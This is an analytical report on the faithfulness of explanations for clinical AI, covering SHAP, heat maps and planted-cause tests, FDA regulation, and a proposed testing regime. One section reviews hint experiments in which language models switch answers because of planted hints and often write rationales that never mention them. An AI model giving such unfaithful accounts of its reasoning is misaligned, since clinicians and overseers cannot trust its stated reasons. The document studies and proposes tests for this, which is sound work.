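Completeness means that the values add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline, as SHAP's do:

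$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the value for feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the patient, and $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the baseline average. A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If a model adds an effect of age to an effect of oxygen level, a linear method's value for age must depend only on the age effect.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the patient's own value, with some of the baseline lying further away. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near this patient and another way elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of any reasonable size.

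A model with one input illustrates the problem. Suppose it predicts risk from oxygen level alone, gives the patient a risk of 0.6, and has a baseline average of 0.4. Completeness forces the value for oxygen to be 0.2, whether a small rise in oxygen would lower this patient's predicted risk, raise it, or leave it unchanged, as long as the model's predictions elsewhere keep the average at 0.4. A doctor who sees +0.2 therefore has no basis for concluding that more oxygen would lower the predicted risk.

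Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with many inputs. For any two ways the model might respond to a feature near the patient, there are models that respond in each way and give the feature the same value. Someone who uses only these values to tell the two apart cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

This means that, without further assumptions, a SHAP value cannot show whether a small change in the feature would change the output, or in which direction. A value of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. One of their examples is a watermark on an X-ray. The same applies to the hospital markers that misled the COVID-19 classifiers, where a SHAP value near zero for the marker would not show that the model didn't rely on it.

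Despite the theorem, SHAP values still add up to the difference from the baseline, and a defender of SHAP could reply that this is all they were meant to do. SHAP also still describes simple cases, such as a linear model, correctly. The theorem does not apply directly to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values do not add up to a difference from a baseline.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether explanations are more reliable on real trained networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with 10 networks for each. They altered one feature or pixel at a time and compared the model's response with what the explanation implied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing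 on images. The image result may not carry over to heat maps, because none of the datasets contained medical images and single pixels matter less to a radiologist than whole regions.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the top scores that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for including every influential feature and no irrelevant ones. They justify the scores partly on the grounds that exact SHAP values satisfy certain mathematical rules, including local accuracy, which is essentially completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues show how little completeness guarantees. An assessor under the AI Act who accepted SHAP for its mathematical properties would be relying on the wrong evidence.

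They suggest querying the model directly instead of relying on an explanation. The tester changes a watermark many times and watches the output to see whether the model responds to it. This is guaranteed to work if the output cannot change abruptly. For a watermark of 10 pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single pixel, so the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features. DeGrave and colleagues needed far fewer runs when they swapped the markers between two X-rays, because they already suspected the markers and changed them as a whole.

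### Choosing between tests that disagree

A regulator that wanted to require a faithfulness test would have to choose one, and the choice can decide which explanation wins. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is more than a matter of measurement error. "Faithful" means that an explanation is accurate about the model, but a red patch does not specify what it is supposed to be accurate about. Tests fill that gap in different ways. The eight that Shanklin and colleagues analyse fall into three groups, which the table applies to the collapsed-lung classifier:

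| What the explanation is taken to mean | Matching test | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the marked area | Remove the area and check that the score falls | A doctor deciding whether the alarm would survive without the drain |
| The marked area is enough to produce the score | Keep only that area and check that the score stays high | A developer checking whether a drain alone sets off the alarm |
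| The numbers show how much each part contributes | Alter several parts and check that the numbers predict the changes | A reviewer checking a list of weighted features |

The tester must also decide which altered inputs to use and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues propose justifying these decisions by what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and its purpose. ROAR falls outside their scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

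Their example comes from lending. When a US lender refuses credit, it must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This effectively requires the explanation to be faithful, which goes further than anything the FDA asks of a heat map, but the lender can still choose how to pick the reasons.

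Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method related to SHAP that compares the refused applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in score among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues first consider which approved applicant to use. They favour someone who only just qualified over someone with an excellent record, because the notice is meant to explain why the refused applicant fell short. The equivalent decision for a heat map is what to put in place of the deleted area. Using a grey square means comparing the patient's X-ray with one that no patient could have. An edited X-ray with ordinary lung where the drain was would be much closer to a case the doctor might see.

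Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 points equally, so the credit history and the borrowing count for 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the borrowing would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the borrowing figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

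Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger the full penalty. Changing one then leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports using a particular kind of comparison applicant but does not determine how to treat joint effects.

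No equivalent rule about reasons exists for diagnostic devices, so the manufacturer's description of the heat map would have to specify what the map shows. "Shows the areas that led to the score" is too vague to test. It could mean that the score depends on the marked area or that the area is enough to produce it. These meanings differ for the patient whose drain and trapped air would each trigger the alarm, because either one is enough to trigger it, but the alarm would still go off if only one were removed.

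## Faithfulness tests that plant a known cause, and written rationales

In a planted-cause test, the tester makes a chosen feature drive the model's output and then checks whether the explanation identifies that feature. This provides a correct answer to compare the explanation with, which is missing when a tester deletes part of an X-ray to check a heat map, because nobody knows beforehand what drove the output.

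For the collapsed-lung classifier, the test could run like this:

1. The tester stamps a small hospital tag on every training X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, and on no others, and trains a copy of the classifier on the result.
2. The tester confirms that the copy relies on the tag. Removing the tag from an X-ray should lower the score, and adding it to a healthy patient's X-ray should raise it.
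3. The tester produces heat maps for tagged X-rays and checks whether they highlight the tag.

The test is valid only with confirmation that the copy relies on the tag. If the copy had learned to recognise trapped air without using the tag, a map that did not highlight the tag would be correct.

### Planted tags in hand and knee X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to test whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not suspect it. Their example is an engineer who receives a knee arthritis model without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

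Researchers planted three signals: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In the bone-age data, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, Adebayo and colleagues added the signal to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the linked class:

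$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, $c$ is the signal, and $j$ is the class linked to that signal. A model counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal.

An ideal map of a model that relies on the tag would mark only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the real maps were to this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. They then repeated the comparison with normal models that saw the same tagged images but ignored the tag, so a high similarity there is a false alarm.

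| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Knee X-rays, model relies on tag | Knee X-rays, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Guided backpropagation marked the tag best when the model relied on it, but it also produced the strongest false alarms. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps matched the ideal almost equally well whether the model relied on the tag or ignored it. A planted-cause test therefore needs a normal model for comparison, because some methods highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the model uses it. For the same reason, a heat map that highlights a hospital marker is weak evidence of a shortcut until someone alters the marker, as DeGrave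 and colleagues did.

All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the testers knew what to look for. Real shortcuts can be just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which does not appear in any one part of the image.

The engineer in the example might see only X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation by comparing the maps of tag-reliant and normal models on untagged images, and concluded that the maps did not definitively reveal the problem. This is their least secure result, because on hand X-rays the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, so the maps did differ. An engineer with no normal model for comparison would still have trouble noticing the difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers another way to measure what explanations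 reveal about unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and not others. The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted signal:

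| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but a rating of 3 did not mean they rejected the model. Only those with both a warning and concept scores rejected it. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag", so it can expose a shortcut only if somebody thinks of testing for it. The participants were judging dog breeds, and radiologists might do better with X-rays.

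### From the doctored model to the product

Researchers can also plant causes in chest X-rays, as Sun and colleagues did in 2023. The result applies to the model trained on the altered X-rays, which has different weights from the product on sale. The planted cause is also unusually simple. A tag has sharp edges, stands apart from the anatomy and predicts the label almost perfectly, whereas a chest drain lies among ribs and trapped air, and the classifier may combine it with several other clues. A heat map that highlights every tag could therefore still miss a drain.

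A pass therefore shows that the method can reveal one kind of cause in one kind of model. A failure is more informative, because if a map misses a plain tag that almost completely determines the output, there is little reason to trust it to reveal a subtler cause. Testers can make a pass more informative by planting features that resemble known shortcuts, such as drains or differences in blur, and by using the product's own design and training procedure.

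Testers can look for shortcuts that already exist instead of planting an artificial tag, but then they don't know in advance which shortcut the model uses. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a system that generates synthetic chest X-rays to show what a model associates with a disease. A radiologist looked for confounders in these images, such as catheters in pictures of pneumonia, and three radiologists then found them in a large proportion of the real X-rays. This is good evidence that the training data contained the confounders, but a tester would still have to remove a catheter from an X-ray to find out whether a particular classifier had used it.

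### Hints as planted causes

With a language model, the tester can plant a cause by adding a hint to the prompt. This requires no retraining, so the test runs on the same model that doctors would use.

The tester asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint such as "the correct answer is option B", and keeps the cases in which the answer switches to B. In those cases the hint very probably caused the answer, so a faithful rationale should mention it:

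$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose rationale mentions the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

If the hint changed 60 answers and the rationales for 18 of them mentioned it, the rate would be 30%. Language models can answer differently each time, so the tester should also repeat the questions without the hint to see how many answers change by chance.

This line of research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which studied unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic extended the research to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1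 with six types of hint on questions from two broad academic benchmarks. *Lie to Me* also cites research that found reasoning was often unfaithful in ordinary use, without planted hints.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to medicine by giving three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no hint, a correct hint or a wrong one.

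| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Followed a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Rationale mentioned the wrong hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

The models would have got few of these questions wrong anyway. ChatGPT missed 8 questions without a hint and followed the wrong hint on 74, so at least 66 of its answers must have changed. The same calculation gives 66 for Claude and 74 for Gemini.

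Claude's 51% is harder to interpret because it covers all 100 questions, including the 20 on which Claude did not follow the hint. Some of those 20 rationales may have mentioned the hint to reject it. Depending on how many did, between 39% and 64% of the rationales for answers that matched the hint acknowledged it.

The scoring method also matters. Afolabi and colleagues searched for phrases that referred to the hint and checked a sample by hand, but warn that the search could miss subtle acknowledgements. Keyword searches can also overcount acknowledgements. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a rationale may mention a hint only in a final check, without the hint having influenced the reasoning, and uses another language model as the judge instead.

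Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages may no longer hold. The percentages also come from general models with default settings. A medical product built on one of these models might add instructions, retrieve guidelines or filter answers, and each addition could change how the product responds to hints and what it writes about them.

Another experiment in the same study shows why testers must confirm that a planted cause affects the models' answers. Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, to see whether the models would then favour B. No rationale mentioned the pattern, but the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time when it was wrong, so there was no influence to mention.

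Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the rationales. They took each step of a model's reasoning, blanked out the corresponding information in the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They conclude that the stated steps often did not drive the predictions. That is plausible, but the answer would also stay the same if another step was enough on its own to support it, as with the drain and the trapped air.

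They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness because the correction rate covers only questions that a model first got wrong, about eight for ChatGPT, and average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the deletions.

### How a correct rationale can be unfaithful

A doctor cannot judge whether a rationale is faithful by checking its medical content, and correct hints show this most clearly. With a correct hint, Claude's score rose from 86 to 100, so the hint probably supplied the answer to about 14 questions. Suppose the rationale for one of these questions lists the patient's symptoms and links them to the right disease without mentioning the hint. A doctor could check every sentence and find no mistake, even though the rationale leaves out the reason the model chose that answer.

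The same thing could happen in a hospital without anybody planting a hint. A referral note might read "suspected collapsed lung", and a model given the note and the X-ray might describe a visible lung edge with no markings beyond it. The description is correct if the lung has collapsed, but if the model took the diagnosis from the note, the radiologist gets the referring doctor's opinion back as if it were an independent finding. When that opinion is wrong, the model could repeat the error and supply textbook signs to support it.

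*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to hint tests on the grounds that a rationale can be faithful without naming the hint. A short rationale has to leave things out, and the reasons it does give may also have influenced the answer. On this view, the test detects incomplete rationales, some of which may be truthful about the reasons they give.

The objection is a good reason not to treat an acknowledgement rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. It is less convincing when the hint reversed the answer, because the rationale then omitted what decided the answer. A radiologist who knew that the model had followed the referral note would give its diagnosis much less weight.

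A high acknowledgement rate would not prove that the rationales are faithful either. A model trained to mention every hint, whether or not it used the hint, would score 100% on this test. As with the planted tags, the tester also needs cases in which the hint is present but has no effect.

*Lie to Me* describes a method called Faithful CoT that avoids the problem for some tasks. The model translates a question into a computer program, and the program produces the answer, so the displayed steps are the steps that ran, as with the FDA's kidney software. The program can faithfully show how it combined "visible lung edge" and "no lung markings" into a diagnosis, but not why the model reported a lung edge.

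### Models that read images and write reasons

A model that reads an X-ray and writes a report can take its answer from the image, the accompanying text or its own earlier sentences. The tester can plant a cause in any of these. Afolabi and colleagues mention earlier research that used suggested answers, embedded metadata and visual patterns as hints. They also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tests medical models under seven kinds of hint. It measures accuracy, whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and whether the model resists a misleading one. No model did well on all three.

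*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) applies a different test to medical models that read images. It edits the model's written reasoning in clinically meaningful ways and checks whether the answer changes to match. For example, a tester might change "air around the right lung" to "no air around the right lung". If the diagnosis stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that sentence.

If the diagnosis changes, the model may depend on its written reasoning, or it may defer to whatever text it receives, as it would to a hint. *Position, Not Provenance* identifies this deference as the dominant confound in medical models that combine images and text, and notes that earlier tests did not control for it. The paper therefore controls where the altered reasoning appears to come from. A manufacturer that ran the test without such a control could conclude that a model's written reasoning is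 faithful when the model is only deferring to the text.

This kind of test also leaves the image out. The model's diagnosis may depend on its sentence "air around the right lung" even though it wrote that sentence because of a chest drain or a referral note. To show that the rationale is faithful to the X-ray, the tester would also have to alter the X-ray and see whether the sentence changed.

### The FDA's discussion paper

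The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. Generative AI includes the language models that write rationales. In the document, the FDA asks for views on 26 questions about risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards and related topics. The document is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA says it does not communicate even proposed expectations about evidence.

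The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. One is the severity of the harm if someone relies on an incorrect output. The other is how independently the function acts, for which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
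| Gives information that directs action | A strong recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat without a clinician |

Risk rises along both axes. Autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke would be riskier than autonomously prescribing the antibiotics, because a mistake could do more harm.

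Explanations could affect where a device falls on the harm axis. The FDA is considering placing measurement and signal-processing functions higher on that axis because users often cannot verify the basis for their outputs. A manufacturer might argue that its diagnostic model belongs lower because it writes out its reasons. If the rationale is unfaithful, the doctor can still compare the stated signs with the X-ray, which is a real safeguard, but cannot verify the basis for the model's answer.

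For evaluation before sale, the FDA considers an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Manufacturers would first run benchmarks, which are standardised tests outside the clinic. They would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the device on real patients' data without showing doctors the output, or in some cases through a prospective clinical study. The consultancy Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

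| Group | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended scope; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent results across repeated runs and rewordings; performance across patient groups |
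| Agentic devices only | Planning, use of tools and human checkpoints |

None of the ten elements covers whether a rationale reports what caused the answer. The communication element comes closest, since it covers whether users understand the device and whether the device encourages automation bias, but a clear and cautious rationale can still be unfaithful. The consistency element could include a hint test, because a robust model should not change its diagnosis when someone adds an irrelevant suggestion. The test would measure the hint's effect on the answer, and the tester would need to score the rationales separately.

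For open-ended outputs, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency also notes that the right thing to test may be the clinician and the device working together. Like reader studies, these forms of clinical confirmation could show that a device gives good answers and helps doctors, but probably not that its rationales are faithful.

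Faithfulness is easier to test in a model than in a doctor, because a tester can run the model on the same patient hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, whereas a doctor would remember the case. The FDA's approach would already require manufacturers to build much of the software needed for these tests. This weakens one possible defence of the approach, which is that medicine also relies on doctors' performance, and licensing exams do not establish whether a doctor's stated reason led to the diagnosis.

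The proposal would usefully require manufacturers to test the finished device, since its instructions and other components can change how the underlying model behaves. If the FDA added a hint test, a manufacturer could not just cite published results for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Public comments and authorised devices

The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA to refine them. It also wanted clinician oversight to be central to the rules. Oversight of a diagnostic language model depends partly on its rationales, because they are what a busy clinician is most likely to read before accepting or rejecting the answer.

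Innolitics favours the FDA's suggestion that it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. As part of that monitoring, independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. They could catch a rationale that contradicted the patient's records, but not a medically sound one that omitted the referral note the model had followed. Repeated automated tests would be more suitable, particularly because the supplier of the underlying model may update it after the device goes on sale.

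Outside the formal comments, Lenz (2026) made a more basic criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*, that the FDA discusses how to measure performance but not how manufacturers should define the design requirements from which pass marks follow. This criticism applies to rationales because a device cannot fail for giving a false rationale if there is no requirement for the rationale to report what influenced the answer.

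Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and says that none appears to use generative AI. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared an UpDoc product with a language-model function on 23 December 2025 (K253281). Innolitics is probably right, since its account is more specific. It describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician, so the medical decisions follow written rules. The clearance is therefore no precedent for a model that diagnoses patients and explains its diagnoses.

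Other products reach users without FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness recommendations and said the feature did not need a submission. A maker of text-based diagnostic software could also present a fluent rationale as the reviewable basis that the decision support exemption requires.

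The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's discussion paper does not specify which generative AI functions count as devices. The firm expects that formal policy could take months or years. So far, the FDA has not told manufacturers to test whether a written rationale is true.

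## How a regime that verified faithfulness would work

Researchers disagree about whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers that took a position and found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the papers span. Most of that debate is about whether to require explanations. But manufacturers already display heat maps without being required to, so regulators also have to decide whether to check them.

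### Whether proven performance is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the leading case against requiring explanations. According to Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, he argued that medical expertise is less explicable than people believe, and that repeated proof that a model works matters more than being able to interpret it. Others compare AI with drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper's observation that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants to great effect without fully knowing how they work. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument because it holds AI to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. On this view, a hospital would be accepting avoidable missed diagnoses if it chose a less accurate model because its doctors could understand it.

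Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to explanations of single cases. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, say the three accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour. But a doctor looking at one patient often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to rely on intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, adds that explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

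Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but concede much of this point for images. If a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure the model recognised the kidney rather than something else in the same place. They think explanations work better for health records, where a highlighted glucose value has a clear meaning.

One reply to the drug comparison is that a drug's effects usually carry over to other hospitals, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. A paper quoted by Blackman and Veerapen gives the example of a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that people can spot such problems without explanations of individual outputs if developers are open about how they built and tested the model. They are right about this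 example, because a trial at the Thai hospital would have revealed the problem and a heat map might not have.

A better argument for explanations is that they can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients, and its performance fell sharply elsewhere. Amann and colleagues argue that explanations let developers catch such errors before clinical validation, which saves time and money. That is true only if the explanations are faithful, since a heat map that wrongly highlighted the lungs would have reassured the developers. Even a faithful heat map might not have helped, because the traces of a particular machine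 can be spread over the whole image.

Amann and colleagues conclude that performance alone is enough only where explanation is impossible. They compare AI with laboratory tests, where doctors know the chemistry in general but cannot explain an individual result. This comparison weakens their conclusion, since doctors have managed without such explanations.

Yoon and colleagues ask who is to blame for a mistake. In their thought experiment, a model misdiagnoses COVID-19 as a common cold and a doctor sends the patient home. A doctor who fully understood the model's faulty reasoning would bear more of the blame than one who could not see it. They suggest that the US exemption for decision support software similarly shifts responsibility to clinicians, because developers face less scrutiny if clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. An unfaithful explanation would make this shift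 unfair, because the doctor would take on responsibility after reviewing reasons the model had not used.

The case for judging clinical AI by its performance is a strong enough reason to reject a blanket requirement for explanations, but not to leave a displayed explanation unchecked. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between thorough evaluation and explainability a false dichotomy. The consistency argument also supports testing heat maps, because a statement about what drove a score is an empirical claim, and London requires empirical proof for such claims.

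### Whether an explanation has to be faithful to help

The newest defence of explanations, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025), argues that explanations added to an opaque model can be valuable even if they do not faithfully replicate its reasoning. It compares them with the explanations human experts give, which often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. In a study it cites, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

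This is a good defence of usefulness, and a manufacturer that claims only usefulness should be able to rely on it. But Hatherley and colleagues also describe a benefit that depends on faithfulness. They cite research in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. An explanation can do this reliably only if it is right about the model's behaviour, which is what most faithfulness tests measure.

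Hatherley and colleagues also give an example of the harm a false reason can do. A manager cites the budget when rejecting a proposal, but is really worried about its effect on their own job. The budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, yet finding more money would not change the decision. Similarly, trapped air is a good reason to diagnose a collapsed lung. But if the classifier actually responded to the chest drain, a doctor shown a map highlighting the air would not know that the classifier might misdiagnose the next patient, who has a drain and no trapped air.

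### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. Hatherley and colleagues quote her argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary.

An explanation that faithfully described everything the model does could replace the model, but a narrower statement can be true without doing so. For example, a tester can check the claim that the model would not have flagged a particular X-ray if the chest drain were not there.

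Rudin's proposal is most practical for tables of measurements. Cinà and colleagues recommend simple models whenever possible. They mention a stroke prediction model that was as accurate as the best machine-learning methods and as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Amann and colleagues reply that traditional interpretable methods perform worse than neural networks for many uses, though they note that Rudin blames poor modelling for the apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

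Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. An interpretable X-ray model needs a first stage that turns pixels into findings, and that stage is usually a neural network. If a model scored "visible lung edge" and "no lung markings" separately and added the points, a reviewer could confirm from the code that the points on the screen were the ones the software had added. But the "lung edge" detector might still respond to the drain, so the first stage would need the same tests as any other network. Manufacturers would still have a reason to choose this design because it leaves less to test.

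### From a claim to a result

The regime described here is a construction, not a regulator's proposal. Two parts have a published basis. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness can be judged only against a definite claim, and that evaluators should report both their choice of test and the justification for it. The FDA has published advice on planned updates. The remaining steps apply common practices in product testing to explanations:

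1. The manufacturer states what the explanation claims to show.
2. The claim determines the test.
3. The manufacturer and the reviewer agree on the cases, the scoring rule and the pass mark before the test.
4. An independent laboratory tests the version that will go on sale.
5. The label states the result, including what the laboratory did not test.
6. The laboratory repeats the test after any update that could affect the model or its explanations.
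7. The manufacturer reports cases in which an explanation turned out to be false in use.

The regime would not require every explanation to be faithful, but each claim would need its own evidence:

| What the manufacturer says about the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It marks the suspected site of disease | A localisation test with a comparison against displaced marks |
| It helps doctors diagnose | A reader study with and without the explanation, including enough of the AI's mistakes |
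| It marks what the alarm depends on | A test that adds or removes possible causes |
| It lists how much each measurement contributed | A test of whether the numbers predict how the score changes |
| It gives the reasons for the answer in words | A test that plants hints and alters both the text and the image |

A manufacturer could try to avoid these requirements by writing only that the software "displays a heat map". The regime would therefore treat any explanation shown for an output as a claim of faithfulness unless the manufacturer displayed a notice beside it, such as "This overlay may not show why the software raised the alarm." A sentence in the manual would not be enough, because a doctor reading an X-ray at night is unlikely to look there.

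US lending law is a partial precedent because it requires lenders to give accurate reasons for their decisions. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the US consumer finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that this duty also covers decisions by complex models. The regulator withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the underlying rules remain. One of their purposes is to discourage discrimination, which a lender could otherwise hide by giving a false but harmless-sounding reason.

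### A submission for the collapsed-lung detector

Suppose the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung detector wants to tell doctors that the red area "shows what the alarm depends on". In its submission, it defines this to mean that the alarm would stop if the red area showed ordinary lung or background instead. It names two shortcuts that the map should reveal, chest drains and the markers that hospitals put on X-rays.

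The laboratory needs cases in which it knows the cause of the alarm. To test the product itself and not a retrained copy, it edits the X-rays and leaves the classifier alone, as in the hint tests for language models. It prepares three sets:

- **Drain causes the alarm.** The laboratory takes X-rays that show no collapsed lung and do not set off the alarm, and adds a realistic drain to each. If the alarm now sounds, the drain caused it, and the X-ray joins the set.
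- **Marker causes the alarm.** The laboratory does the same with a hospital's marker.
- **Drain is irrelevant.** The laboratory takes X-rays with a collapsed lung on one side and adds a drain on the other. It keeps those in which the alarm continues without the drain but stops when an editor replaces the trapped air with ordinary lung.

The third set reveals when a map highlights every drain, whether or not the alarm depends on the drain. The laboratory also pastes patches of ordinary lung or background into the same places to check that the editing itself does not set off the alarm.

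To pass, a map's highest cell must touch the added object in the first two sets and must not touch it in the third. If a drain crosses 6 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 map, a map that peaked at random would hit it 12% of the time, so a long run of hits would be very unlikely to be luck.

The pass mark is no errors in 59 independent cases per set. If the map got only 95% of such cases right, the chance of 59 correct results in a row would be

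$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

This is just under 5%. With no errors, the laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the map is right in at least about 95% of such cases. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Set | Correct | Lower bound (95% confidence) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain causes the alarm | 59 of 59 | 95% | Pass |
| Marker causes the alarm | 56 of 59 | 87% | Fail |
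| Drain is irrelevant | 59 of 59 | 95% | Pass |

The manufacturer cannot make its original claim because the map missed too many markers. It can improve the map and retest it on new cases, or limit the claim to drains. The label might then read: "In tests of version 3.2, the red area marked the chest drain in all 59 X-rays where an added drain had caused the alarm. It missed the hospital's marker in 3 of 59. Do not rely on it to reveal other causes of false alarms."

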